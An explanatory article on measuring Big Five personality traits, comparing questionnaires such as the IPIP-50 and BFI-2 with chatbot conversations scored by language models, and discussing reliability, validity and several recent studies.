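# Measuring Personality by Conversation Instead of Questionnaire, in People and in Language Models

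## Personality traits, questionnaires and how a measure is judged

Personality assessment measures how people typically think, feel and behave. Psychologists usually use a questionnaire, in which a person rates how well fixed statements such as "Like order" describe them, and a scoring key converts the ratings into trait scores. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made a second method practical. A chatbot holds a guided conversation with the person, and a program derives the scores from the transcript. Researchers use both methods on people and on language models themselves. Judging whether conversation can replace the questionnaire requires knowing how good the questionnaire is and what counts as evidence that any personality score is right.

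### What a trait is

*Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) defines personality traits as relatively stable patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving that vary across people. Talkativeness is a trait, according to Noba's textbook chapter *Personality Traits*, because people who talk a lot at home tend to talk a lot at work, talkative thirty-year-olds tend to become talkative forty-year-olds, and some people talk far more than others. Using speech at all is not a trait, since nearly everyone does it. Traits are also matters of degree. Most people score near the middle on extraversion, so "introvert" and "extravert" name the two ends of one scale rather than two kinds of person.

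Languages have thousands of words for such differences. In the 1930s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found almost 18,000 in the dictionary. Many overlap: people who call themselves sociable tend to call themselves friendly too. Researchers reduced the list to a few broad dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds ratings that rise and fall together. The Big Five is the most widely accepted result. Someone high in openness enjoys seeing people with new kinds of haircuts and piercings. A highly conscientious person is never late for a date. An extravert is the life of the party, while an introvert would rather spend the evening reading. A very agreeable person goes along with other people's political opinions, and a person high in neuroticism worries constantly about little things. Psychologists often reverse this last trait and call it emotional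 stability. Each of the five divides into narrower components called facets, such as orderliness within conscientiousness, though no list of facets is generally accepted.

The Big Five are only a convenient summary. Schwaba and colleagues write that they are "not the ground truth": other languages and cultures yield other structures, some traits (such as humor) fall outside the five, and anger combines low agreeableness with high neuroticism. The psychologist Walter Mischel raised a deeper objection in 1968, arguing that behavior is much less consistent across situations than trait words imply. A child who cheats on tests may follow every rule in a game. If Mischel was even partly right, people rating a statement like "Am always prepared" have to average over very different occasions, and they may not all do it the same way.

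### From ratings to a score

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of such statements. Its 50-item Big Five questionnaire, the IPIP-50, has ten statements per trait, and respondents rate each on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". The openness scale is called intellect or imagination, and the neuroticism scale is reversed and called emotional stability. Respondents are told to describe themselves as they are now, compared with others of the same sex and about the same age.

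Some statements describe the high end of a trait and others the low end. Under IPIP's scoring rule, a high-end statement earns 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" and 5 for "Very Accurate", and a low-end statement earns the reverse. The points then add up to the trait score. Here is how an imaginary respondent might fare on four of the ten conscientiousness items:

| Statement | Direction | Answer | Points |
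|---|---|---|---|
| Am always prepared | + | Moderately Accurate | 4 |
| Leave my belongings around | − | Moderately Inaccurate | 4 |
| Get chores done right away | + | Neither | 3 |
| Shirk my duties | − | Very Inaccurate | 5 |

The total is 16, on a scale from 4 to 20. Without the reversal, the same answers would total 10, and this fairly dutiful person would score below the midpoint. The range for all ten items is 10 to 50. Many researchers instead report the average per item, which is 4.0 for these four items.

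Reversed items also guard against yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they contain, but they do so fully only when a scale has as many low-end items as high-end ones. Someone who answers "Moderately Accurate" to all 50 IPIP statements scores 30 on extraversion, exactly the midpoint, because that scale has five items in each direction. The same person scores 24 on emotional stability, which has two high-end items and eight low-end ones, and 34 on intellect, which has seven and three. They come out slightly neurotic and slightly imaginative only because they gave the same answer to every statement. This is a small example of method variance, a difference between scores that comes from how the tester obtained them and not from the trait.

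*The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) presents a questionnaire designed to remove this fault. It has 60 short phrases, twelve per trait. Six describe a high level of the trait and six a low level, so a person who agrees with everything scores at the midpoint of every scale. On the form that UC San Diego reproduces, a typical item is "Is persistent, works until the task is finished", and the five answers run from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly". The BFI-2 also gives scores for 15 facets, three per trait, with four items each. Conscientiousness, for example, divides into organization, productiveness and responsibility. Soto and John call neuroticism "Negative Emotionality" and openness "Open-Mindedness", because laypeople tend to hear "neuroticism" as a diagnosis and "openness" as sociability.

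A raw score means little without norms, the figures that show how other people score. In Soto and John's internet sample of 1,000 adults, the average for conscientiousness was 3.43, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average) of 0.77. A person who scores 4.0 is therefore about three quarters of a standard deviation above average. The average for openness was 3.92, so a 4.0 on that trait is close to average. The comparison group also matters, since the openness average among students was only 3.66.

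### Correlation and reliability

Nearly all the evidence about personality measures consists of correlation coefficients. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, expresses how closely two sets of scores agree in how they rank and space people. Researchers compute it by converting each person's two scores into standard deviations above or below the group average, multiplying the two, and averaging the products over everyone. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. At *r* = .5, people who score one standard deviation above average on one measure score, on average, half a standard deviation above average on the other. The coefficient ignores differences in overall level, so if a chatbot rated everyone exactly ten points higher than a questionnaire did, the correlation would still be 1.

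Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. The simplest check is to give the same test twice. A student who takes the BFI-2 in March and again in May should rank about the same among classmates both times. Soto and John retested 110 students after eight weeks, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of .80 for the five traits and .73 for the facets.

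A second check needs only one sitting. It asks whether the items of a scale agree with each other, and its usual index is Cronbach's alpha. With *k* items whose average correlation with one another is *r̄*, the standardized version is

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

IPIP reports that the items on its longer, 20-item conscientiousness scale correlate at only .27 on average. The scale's alpha is still .88, because the quirks of single items cancel out in the sum. With the same average correlation, ten items would give an alpha of .79, and four would give .60. Alpha averages .87 across the BFI-2 traits.

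Raising alpha can make a scale less useful, because the easiest way to do it is to ask nearly the same question repeatedly, and Soto and John point out that such a narrow scale predicts a narrower range of outcomes. Low reliability is also a problem, since random error weakens every correlation involving the score. IPIP's 20-item agreeableness scale correlates .57 with an older set of adjective ratings for the same trait. Dividing .57 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here taken as .88 each, gives an estimate of .65 for the correlation between error-free scores.

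### Validity without a true value

A personality test can give perfectly repeatable results and still measure the wrong thing. A manufacturer can check a bathroom scale against a standard weight, but there is no equivalent standard for agreeableness. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot conversations with the IPIP-50 questionnaire as the benchmark. They concede that the lack of an independent standard makes validation "inherently circular", because the IPIP-50 is itself a self-report open to bias.

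What psychologists do instead is ask whether a score behaves as a measure of the trait ought to behave. Construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the trait it is named after, is a judgment built up from several kinds of relation. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, distinguish four that matter for conversation scores:

- Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait: people who score high on extraversion in a questionnaire should also score high when a chatbot interviews them.
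- Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores for different traits stay distinct: a chatbot that gives every friendly talker high marks for both extraversion and conscientiousness lacks it.
- Criterion validity is the relation of a score to an outside outcome: students with higher conscientiousness scores should tend to get better grades.
- Incremental validity is what a score adds to prediction beyond a measure already in use: a conversation score has it if grade forecasts improve when it joins the questionnaire score.

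The first two have to be interpreted together. Soto and John correlated the BFI-2 with five other Big Five questionnaires. Scores for the same trait correlated at between .72 and .92 on average, with the highest figure for the BFI-2's own predecessor. Scores for different traits correlated at about .21 in absolute value. This gap is the evidence that the scales measure five traits rather than one general tendency to describe oneself favorably. The five are not wholly separate, though, since extraversion and neuroticism correlate at about −.35 within the BFI-2.

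These comparisons are flattering, though, because the same people were filling in much the same kind of form. When Soto and John had 184 people rated by someone who knew them, self-ratings and peer ratings correlated .69 for extraversion, .63 for neuroticism, .53 for conscientiousness, .51 for agreeableness and .42 for openness. A conversation score that correlates .5 with a questionnaire score is therefore weak compared with a second questionnaire, but about as good as a rating from someone who knows the person.

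"Circular" is therefore somewhat too strong. Peer ratings and grades do not come from the person's own account, so they can indicate which of two conflicting self-descriptions is more accurate. But a correlation between conversation and questionnaire scores can't by itself show which score is wrong where they differ, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the conversation had also reproduced the questionnaire's errors.

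### The record of self-report

One well-known error is social desirability bias, the tendency to answer in ways that make one look good. Job applicants have an obvious motive for it. Dukanovic and Krpan note that "lie scales", sets of items meant to catch people who claim improbable virtue, can detect the bias but do not show what the person would have scored by answering honestly. Limited self-knowledge is harder to establish. The modest agreement between self-ratings and peer ratings is consistent with it, but the peer may be the one who is mistaken, or may never have seen how imaginative the person is.

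Longer questionnaires are more precise but more tiring to complete. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, the questionnaire's official page, offers 30-item and 15-item forms for studies where time or fatigue is a pressing concern, but still recommends the full 60-item form because it is more reliable and valid. Matšenas and colleagues add that questionnaires miss how behavior varies with context, a practical version of Mischel's complaint. For example, a person who is always prepared for work but never for holidays has no way to record that difference, and no one asks a follow-up question that might reveal it.

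Questionnaires do have the advantage that everyone answers the same items. The 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, an international study, used the 15-item BFI-2 in 24 languages and 29 countries, and Rammstedt documents the work of making the 39 resulting versions comparable. A conversation that adapts to each person gives up some of that sameness by design. How much sameness is necessary is open to question, since IPIP prescribes no standard order or format for its items and holds that small variations hardly affect results. But a score can be compared directly with published averages only if it uses the same answer scale.

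The strongest argument for questionnaires is their long record of prediction. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) tried to replicate 78 published links between a Big Five trait and a life outcome, with a median of 1,504 participants. The link reappeared in the expected direction in 87% of the attempts, typically at 77% of its original strength. All the new data came from self-report surveys taken at one point in time, and the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes* reports that effects tended to be larger where the original study had also measured the outcome by self-report. Part of this apparent prediction may therefore be people describing themselves consistently on two forms.

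Grades are a cleaner test. *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association* (Dang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 84 studies with 45,477 university students and estimated the effect of each trait with the other four held constant. Students one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness performed about a fifth of a standard deviation better academically (a coefficient of .199). No other trait had a coefficient above .07 in absolute value. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022), a synthesis of 54 meta-analyses with 554,778 participants, found a similar correlation of .19 between conscientiousness and performance of all kinds, and correlations of about .10 for the other traits.

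These effects are dependable but small. A correlation of .19 corresponds to less than 4% of the variance in performance. The correlations with income and educational attainment are even smaller. *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes* reports that, averaged over six studies, every single-trait correlation except that between openness and education was below .10. There is plenty of room for a better measure, but Sun, Oswald and Hough argue in *From Likert Scale to the Chatbot*, a review of personality assessment in hiring, that artificial intelligence amplifies the long-standing problems of response bias, fairness and validation.

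## How a conversation is turned into trait scores

Unlike a questionnaire, a conversation has no scoring key prepared in advance, so the system's designers must decide what to ask, when to stop and how much each answer counts toward a trait. Matšenas and colleagues published all their questions and both prompts (the written instructions given to a language model), so their system is easy to follow from the first question to the final score.

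### Twenty short conversations

Participants held 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google. The conversations took place in a web application, with four for each Big Five trait. Each opened with a fixed question. One conscientiousness question asked how the person had recently prepared for something important, and one openness question asked where they would like to travel and why.

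Matšenas and colleagues set rules for writing the questions. Each question should be about what the person did rather than what they would do, be specific enough to prevent vague answers, and not feel like a test. They ruled out "Are you organized?" because it names the trait and invites a flattering answer. They also checked the questions against the IPIP-50 to keep overlap small, because two methods with the same questions will agree for that reason alone.

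The final 20 questions follow these rules only partly. Eight ask about a particular event, and the rest, including all four extraversion questions, ask about habits, preferences or feelings. One extraversion question, "How do you feel about being the center of attention?", is very close to the IPIP-50 item "Don't mind being the center of attention". The chat and the questionnaire agreed best on extraversion, and some of that agreement may come from the similar wording.

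Each question comes with two more pieces of text, which the researchers call guidance and criteria. For the question "Tell me about the last time you disagreed with someone. What happened?", the guidance lists what to find out: whether the person is direct, avoidant or compromising, how heated they got, and whether they cared more about the relationship or about being right. It also covers likely problems, such as a theoretical answer, in which case the model should ask for a recent example. The criteria specify what to look for, when to follow up and when to give up, which for this question is after two failed attempts to get a concrete example.

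The program inserts these texts into a general prompt with instructions for the model to talk as if to a friend over coffee. The model should stay on one topic, ask at most one follow-up, and stop as soon as the person has given a concrete example with details. It must not mention the Big Five. Each conversation should take 2 to 2.5 minutes, so all 20 should take 40 to 50 minutes, and the program limits the participant to ten messages per conversation. Some instructions conflict, since two attempts at a concrete example don't fit into one follow-up. The model has to resolve such conflicts itself, and may do so differently for different participants.

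### One answer, followed through

Suppose a participant answers the disagreement question by saying that they don't really argue with people and usually let others have their way. The answer doesn't describe a specific event. The guidance for people who say they avoid conflict is to explore what they do instead, so the model asks whether they can remember a recent time when they let something go. The participant replies that last week a flatmate moved their shared cleaning day to Sunday, when the participant normally visits a sister. The participant told the flatmate it was fine, did their half of the cleaning on Friday night, and stayed annoyed for a day or two.

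The participant has now described an action and a feeling from a specific event, so the model should stop asking questions. It thanks the participant and adds a marker that closes the conversation. Asking how they usually feel when plans change would break the prompt's rule against repetitive questions.

A scorer would take giving way to the flatmate as evidence of cooperation, a facet of agreeableness. Calling the change fine while resenting it counts against sincerity, which the scoring prompt places under the same trait. Doing the cleaning early suggests conscientiousness, and the lingering annoyance is a small sign of neuroticism. The failure to object might also indicate low assertiveness, a facet of extraversion. A questionnaire item counts toward one scale, but this story bears on four traits, and the scorer has to decide how strong the evidence is for each. Without the follow-up,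 the scorer would have had only the claim about letting others have their way, which suggests high agreeableness and not much else.

### The scoring model

After the conversations end, a separate scoring model reads all 20 transcripts together. It gives each trait a whole number from 0 to 120, where 0–40 is low, 41–80 moderate and 81–120 high. With each score it must give three brief pieces of evidence, two or three sentences of reasoning, and a confidence level of low, moderate or high. The researchers then rescale the scores to 0–100.

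Matšenas and colleagues separated the two models to prevent anchoring. An interviewing model that had already rated someone as disagreeable might slant its next question toward finding more disagreeableness. The separation only partly prevents this, because the interviewing model still has information on which trait each question is about.

Under the scoring prompt, behavior also counts more than self-description, because people's descriptions of themselves may not match what they do. In the invented example, the Friday night cleaning should outweigh the remark about letting others have their way. This is sensible, but the model has only the participant's account of the behavior, which can be as flattering as a rating, though a detailed story is probably harder to make up than a tick in a box. A story about one exam also covers only that occasion, whereas someone rating "Am always prepared"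 can draw on years of them. If Mischel was right about how much behavior varies between situations, four stories per trait is a small sample.

The prompt has other weaknesses. It lists "minimal evidence of trait" as a reason for a low score, but instructs the model to score between 50 and 70 when it has too little information. A participant who shows hardly any sign of anxiety could therefore get a 20 or a 60 for neuroticism, depending on which instruction the model follows. The prompt names six facets for each trait, 30 in all, which exceeds the number of questions. It also instructs the model to look for morning routines and the upkeep of the person's living space, which none of the questions cover.

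One way to make sure every facet comes up is to write a question for each, as at least one chatbot built for hiring does. But then each facet score depends on a single answer, with no second answer to check it against.

Interpreting the scores is a harder problem. A questionnaire score can be compared with published norms, but a 90 from the scoring model means only that the trait seemed strongly expressed, because there is no reference group. This doesn't affect correlations with a questionnaire, which don't depend on the overall level of the scores. But when the average chat score differs from the average questionnaire score, as it did for two of the five traits, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the participants or from what the model scores as high.

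### Training the scorer on known scores

The older approach avoids this problem by learning the scale from data. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, had undergraduates talk to a chatbot from the company Juji for 20 to 30 minutes and also fill in a 300-item IPIP questionnaire. A program then extracted features from each person's text, and machine learning algorithms inferred the personality scores from them. In the simplest version of such a model, with features *x₁* to *xₚ*, the predicted score is

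*ŷ* = *b₀* + *b₁x₁* + … + *bₚxₚ*,

and training chooses the weights *b* that make the squared differences between predicted and actual questionnaire scores as small as possible. The fitted weights can then score new people who never see the questionnaire.

The predictions are in questionnaire units, so the questionnaire's usual norms roughly apply. But this method requires many people to complete both the chat and the questionnaire (Fan and colleagues had 1,444), and it treats the questionnaire scores as correct. If shy people with a high opinion of themselves overrate their extraversion, a model that correctly identified them as shy would be marked wrong, and training would push it toward the inflated score.

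A model can be trained to predict interviewers' ratings instead of self-reports. Liu (2023), in *Assessing Personality through a Chatbot-based Structured Interview*, used chatbot interviews with 1,043 employees to train one set of models to predict the employees' own questionnaire scores and another to predict interviewers' ratings of them. The models trained on interviewers' ratings gave better scores overall.

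Liu also varied how much text the models used. Models trained on everything a person had written agreed well with the target scores but separated the five traits poorly. Models that used only the answers to questions about the trait in question separated the traits much better, with mixed results for reliability and agreement. A plausible explanation is that a model given all the text picks up general qualities, such as fluency or length, which then affect its scores for every trait. Matšenas and colleagues also used all the text, giving one scoring model all 20 transcripts. The cleaning story can then count toward conscientiousness, but one charming answer can also raise several scores at once.

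Training a model specifically to score personality may no longer be necessary. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* reports that a language model given only a prompt performed comparably to human raters. It also found that people wrote significantly fewer words to the chatbot than they spoke to human interviewers, and no model, trained or prompted, can score what a person didn't mention.

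### Filling in the questionnaire for someone else

Researchers can have a model fill out a personality questionnaire about a person instead of asking it for a trait score directly. The model reads the transcript and rates how well statements such as "Tends to be lazy" describe the person, and the questionnaire's usual scoring key converts those ratings into trait scores. Rating each item makes the model consider each part of a trait. It also makes the result easier to inspect, because researchers can trace a surprising conscientiousness score to particular items.

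Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, compared the two methods on interviews with 102 people, nearly all of them men. Human interviewers had asked everyone the same five questions, about the previous day, a recent challenge, how they coped with it, an unpleasant event and a good one. The benchmark was the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two items for each of the five traits. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini either scored the traits directly from 1 to 5 or rated the ten items first.

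Zhu and colleagues conclude that the item method is more accurate because it brought the group's average closer to the questionnaire average in seven of ten comparisons (five traits for each of two models). For example, the gap for GPT-4o's openness scores shrank from 0.38 points to 0.09. The item method was worse in the other three comparisons, and the gap for GPT-4o mini's conscientiousness scores grew from 0.16 to 0.48.

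However, close averages are poor evidence of accuracy, because a program that gave every participant the group average would have a gap of zero without distinguishing between any of them. Correlations are the relevant test. They ranged from −.09 to .19 for direct scoring and from −.22 to .26 for the individual items, so neither method told these 102 people apart very well.

The interviews may partly explain the poor results, since the questions were not aimed at particular traits. It can't have helped that the researchers also removed punctuation and common English words before scoring. Standard lists of such words include "not", and if theirs did, "I was not nervous" became "nervous". So the study is a weak test of item-by-item scoring on a proper transcript.

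### Five opponents and a game

*Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate comparison. Its system, Multi-PR GPA, is based on the idea that people show different sides of themselves to different partners, which is close to Mischel's objection. It therefore replaces the interviewer with five opponents in a game. Each opponent is a language model prompted to be extreme on one Big Five trait. For example, one is very agreeable and another is very anxious and irritable.

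The game is based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the participant talks freely with the opponent, by voice or text, and then both secretly choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 2 points each. A defector facing a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Two defectors also get 0 each, whereas in the standard game they would each get slightly more than a cooperator facing a defector. A participant therefore loses no points by cooperating with someone who is sure to defect, so doing so is weaker evidence of a cooperative character. Participants played six rounds with each opponent and learned only afterwards that the study was about personality.

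The scoring model receives the dialogue and the choices, along with an emotion label for each of the participant's utterances and notes on the traits that seemed to show in each round. It then scores the traits in one of two ways. Direct scoring uses a single request for all five traits. Item-by-item scoring uses 44 requests, one for each item of the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), and the researchers say it takes 44 times as much computation.

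The table gives each method's typical error against the participants' own BFI-44 scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. The last column gives the standard deviation of the questionnaire scores, taken from *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), whose participants appear to be the same 42 students (21 men and 21 women, with the same average age).

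| Trait | GPT-4o mini, direct | GPT-4o mini, by item | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, by item | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Agreeableness | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Neuroticism | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Item-by-item scoring has the smaller error in seven of the ten comparisons. Direct scoring does better on extraversion with both models. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest this may be because extraversion shows in how much and how eagerly someone talks. On average, item-by-item scoring reduces the error by 0.06 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.16 for GPT-4o, which is a small improvement for 44 times the computation.

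The last column is more troubling. Ignoring the game and giving every participant the group's average questionnaire score would produce a root mean square error equal to the standard deviation. All 20 errors in the table are larger than that.

The game scores may still be useful, because a scorer that ranked everyone correctly but placed them all a point too high would also have large errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues noticed that the models gave flattering scores, particularly for conscientiousness, and recalibration could fix such a bias. But we would need correlations, rather than error figures, to know how well the models ranked people. In a coarser test, sorting participants into high and low on each trait, Multi-PR GPA was right 67% of the time on average, against 58 to 59% for three other prompting methods. A score of 94% on agreeableness raised that average, and the lowest questionnaire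 score for that trait in the group was 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. On the other four traits it was right 57 to 69% of the time.

Using all five opponents usually gave smaller errors than using one. But talking to more opponents also produces more text, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of varied opponents from the effect of more text.

### More talk, no better scores

The second paper suggests that more text alone doesn't make the scores more accurate. Zhang, Liao and colleagues released the games as a Chinese-language dataset called Personality-1260, after its 1,260 rounds (42 people, five opponents, six rounds each). They had six language models score each participant from the first round, then from the first two, and so on up to all six. No model's error fell by more than about 0.01 points. GPT-4.1 Nano had the lowest first-round error, an average of 0.62 points per trait,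 which rose to 0.66 with all six rounds. Claude 4 Sonnet's error rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while GPT-4.1's stayed at 0.65.

Human raters also became less accurate with more rounds. Four doctoral students in psychology scored the same dialogues, and their average error rose from 0.63 with one round to 0.71 with six. One reason may be that participants lost interest, since they exchanged about six turns with an opponent in the first round and about four in each later one. Another may be that repeated rounds of the same game reveal strategy more than character. The paper's recommendation of longer interactions for measuring openness is doubtful. Some models scored that trait best near the end, but all four students got worse at it as the rounds went on, and one student's error rose from 0.58 to 0.94.

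Guessing the group average for everyone would give an average error of at most 0.56 points per trait. Like the models, the trained students did no better than this, perhaps because thirty rounds of bargaining don't contain enough information about how tidy or imaginative a person is.

The opponent's personality did affect accuracy. In the first round, errors for neuroticism were lower with the neurotic opponent than with the agreeable, extraverted or open ones. If this holds up, an interviewing model's manner can affect the scores, and a friendlier version of the same chatbot could score the same people differently.

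The four students largely agreed on how people ranked on a trait, but some gave consistently higher scores than others. The usual remedy is behavioral rating anchors, which describe what an answer at each score level looks like. For the disagreement question, an invented anchor for a low agreeableness score might be "insulted the other person or refused to hear their side", and one for a high score "looked for a solution that suited both". The prompts that Matšenas and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used have anchors, but these are general phrases like "strong, consistent evidence across multiple conversations", which apply to any trait and leave the scorer to decide what strong evidence is.

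### ChatFive and the questionnaire in chat form

A chatbot can also start from an existing questionnaire and rewrite its items as conversation. *ChatFive* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024) does this with GPT-4 and the 50 IPIP items. One component turns the ten items for a trait into open questions that fit what the person has already said and are meant to keep the intent of the originals. After each free-text answer, another component reviews the dialogue and either ends the test or chooses as the subject of the next question the trait it has assessed with the least confidence. Two more components give empathetic replies and explain questions the person finds unclear.

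Twenty volunteers tried both ChatFive and the ordinary questionnaire, and 17 preferred ChatFive for future tests. They answered between 8 and 24 questions, about 13 on average. ChatFive's scores correlated .77 with the questionnaire for conscientiousness and extraversion, .35 for agreeableness, .33 for openness and −.02 for neuroticism. With 20 people these figures are very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for openness runs from about −.13 to .67), but the differences between traits have a likely cause. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that ChatFive had asked many questions about traits like extraversion and stopped early on the traits it scored badly, evidently because the confidence estimates used to decide when to stop were wrong.

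ChatFive's scores come from the dialogue, so they are conversation scores even though the questions are based on a questionnaire. *LLM-Based Interview Bot for Student Big Five Assessment and Career Recommendation* describes a hybrid that keeps IPIP's rule-based scoring and adds a conversation run by GPT-3.5 Turbo. To the extent that the hybrid's scores come from the student's own ratings, they are still questionnaire scores. Such a design keeps the questionnaire's norms and known reliability, but also any biases in the ratings.

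### Three meanings of "dynamic"

Matšenas and colleagues call their method a dynamic alternative to questionnaires. "Dynamic" can mean that the next question depends on the last answer, that the test's length varies by person, or that the method tracks how a person changes over time.

Follow-up questions are the easiest to achieve, and most of these systems have them in some form, but the systems differ in what a follow-up can draw on. In the system of Matšenas and colleagues, each of the 20 conversations starts from a fresh prompt, so the model can clarify an answer but can't compare it with answers from earlier conversations. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), the interviewer asks ten open questions, then three to five follow-ups based on all ten answers, partly to probe inconsistencies, which isn't possible with a questionnaire. But among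 the 46 participants, adding the follow-ups barely changed how often GPT-5 correctly placed people as high or low on the Big Five (60.4% without them and 61.7% with them).

Adaptive stopping can apply to each conversation or to the whole test. Matšenas and colleagues let the model end each conversation early, but everyone still gets all 20 questions. ChatFive adapts the length of the whole test, and its results show the danger of letting a model determine when it has enough information to stop. Requiring a minimum number of answers for every trait would be safer.

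None of these systems tracks change over time. Each produces one set of scores from one sitting, and even the 30-round games have a single questionnaire result as their target. Running a chatbot every month would be easy, but telling real change from noise is harder. If *r* is the correlation between repeated tests in people who haven't changed, the standard error of one person's change, in standard deviations of the score, is √(2(1 − *r*)). The BFI-2 has an eight-week retest correlation of .80. Using that as *r* gives a standard error of 0.63, so a person's score would have to move by about 1.2 standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation. Matšenas and colleagues did not retest anyone but list retesting as future work.

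## Three views on replacing the questionnaire for people

Psychologists who agree that a program can score personality from a conversation still disagree about what to do with the scores. Some expect conversation to replace the questionnaire, some would use the two together, and some doubt that conversation scores are yet a measure of personality in their own right. The same person can be sympathetic to more than one view. Tianjun Sun, for example, co-authored Fan's study of the Juji chatbot and *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, which recommends chatbot scores as a complement to existing methods. In their review, Sun and colleagues also argue that new technology must not displace psychometric principles.

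### Conversation as a replacement

Jinyan Fan, the Auburn University psychologist who led the Juji study, comes closest to predicting replacement. In the university's *How well can an AI chatbot measure your personality?*, he says he expects AI-based assessment to dominate traditional assessment over time, particularly if researchers can further establish the quality of its scores. But he calls doing without questionnaires altogether "a dangerous idea" that is "not here yet". Matšenas and colleagues write that conversation can "complement or even partially replace" questionnaires in tools for dating, hiring and education.

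One argument for replacing the questionnaire with a conversation is that people no longer have to judge their own personality. They describe what they did, and a scorer with no stake in the result makes the judgment. When an answer is vague, the chatbot can ask for an example.

Fan adds that a conversation is harder to fake. Job applicants can easily tell which questionnaire answers look good, but they don't know which features of their language an algorithm uses. Heimann, Ingold and colleagues (2020) argue in *Who will go the extra mile?* that open questions are harder to fake because they demand more mental effort than rating scales. They also cite earlier research that found less deliberate distortion in interviews than on questionnaires.

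Fan's argument applies better to his own system than to newer ones. The Juji algorithm relied on statistical features of the text that an applicant could hardly guess. A language model told to look for helpfulness reads a story much as a person would, and an applicant asked to describe the last time someone wanted a favor can guess what sounds good. The effort argument is stronger, since the applicant still needs a plausible story, although someone typing at home can have another language model write it.

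### Trait activation theory

Two theories explain why questions might bring out personality. According to the first, trait activation theory, people express a trait when the situation contains cues relevant to it. *Trait Activation Theory*, by Tett, Simonet and colleagues, traces the theory to papers from 2000 and 2003. The psychologist David Funder gives an example in *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter. Extraverts and introverts behave very differently at a party, but on a bus almost everyone just sits there, so an observer learns little about anyone's extraversion even on a long ride.

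*Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* tested this idea on a trait that strangers usually judge badly. The researchers filmed 50 people in a socially stressful situation and in three less relevant ones, and strangers rated their neuroticism from short clips. The researchers compared these ratings with a combination of self-reports and reports from people who knew the participants. The ratings were significantly more accurate for the stressful situation, the only one in which the more neurotic people looked and sounded more nervous.

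In an interview, the question is the cue. For *Beyond traditional interviews*, Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024) recorded 710 people on video as they answered eight questions about extraversion and conscientiousness, then trained a program to predict both traits from their words, faces and voices. The program's predictions accounted for more of the variation in a trait when the answers came from questions relevant to that trait.

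This supports asking targeted questions, but a question about a disagreement prompts a memory, which the person then edits, rather than starting a disagreement. A typed chat would also lack the nervous faces and voices in the neuroticism experiment. The theory therefore gives more support to choosing questions carefully than to expecting a chat to bring out traits the way a party does.

Questions about behavior may not be the best ones to ask, although Matšenas and colleagues assume they are. The W. W. Norton chapter describes a 1984 study in which people listened to recorded interviews and rated the speakers on 100 traits. Their ratings agreed better with those of the speakers themselves and the speakers' close friends when the interviews were about thoughts and feelings than when they were about daily activities. A chatbot that moves quickly from how someone felt to what they did may miss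 useful evidence.

### The realistic accuracy model

Funder's realistic accuracy model describes four steps required for one person to judge another correctly. The person being judged must do something relevant to the trait, the information must be available to the judge, the judge must detect it, and the judge must use it correctly. In Funder's example, someone runs into a burning building and rescues a family. A passerby can judge that person's courage only by being there, noticing the rescue and interpreting it as brave.

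The same steps apply to a chatbot. Suppose a woman finds an error in a report the night before it is due and stays up to redo the figures. Her behavior is relevant to conscientiousness, but it is available to the chatbot only if she mentions it. The scoring model must then detect it in a long transcript and correctly interpret it as a sign of conscientiousness, anxiety or both. A failure at any step makes the judgment unreliable. If each of the four steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

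According to the chapter, efforts to improve accuracy have traditionally focused on getting judges to reason better, which helps only with the last step. A more capable scoring model has much the same limitation, because it can't interpret a story the person never told. Questions help with the earlier steps. Funder suggests using them and steering the conversation to draw out cues, and this is the best theoretical argument for using a chatbot that guides the conversation rather than a program that reads text the person has already written.

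Typing weakens this advantage. *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* reports that people used more cues to judge others in face-to-face conversation than in online chat, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Typed answers are also shorter, averaging 48 words in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, compared with 166 for spoken ones. Follow-up questions may make up for only some of the information lost by typing.

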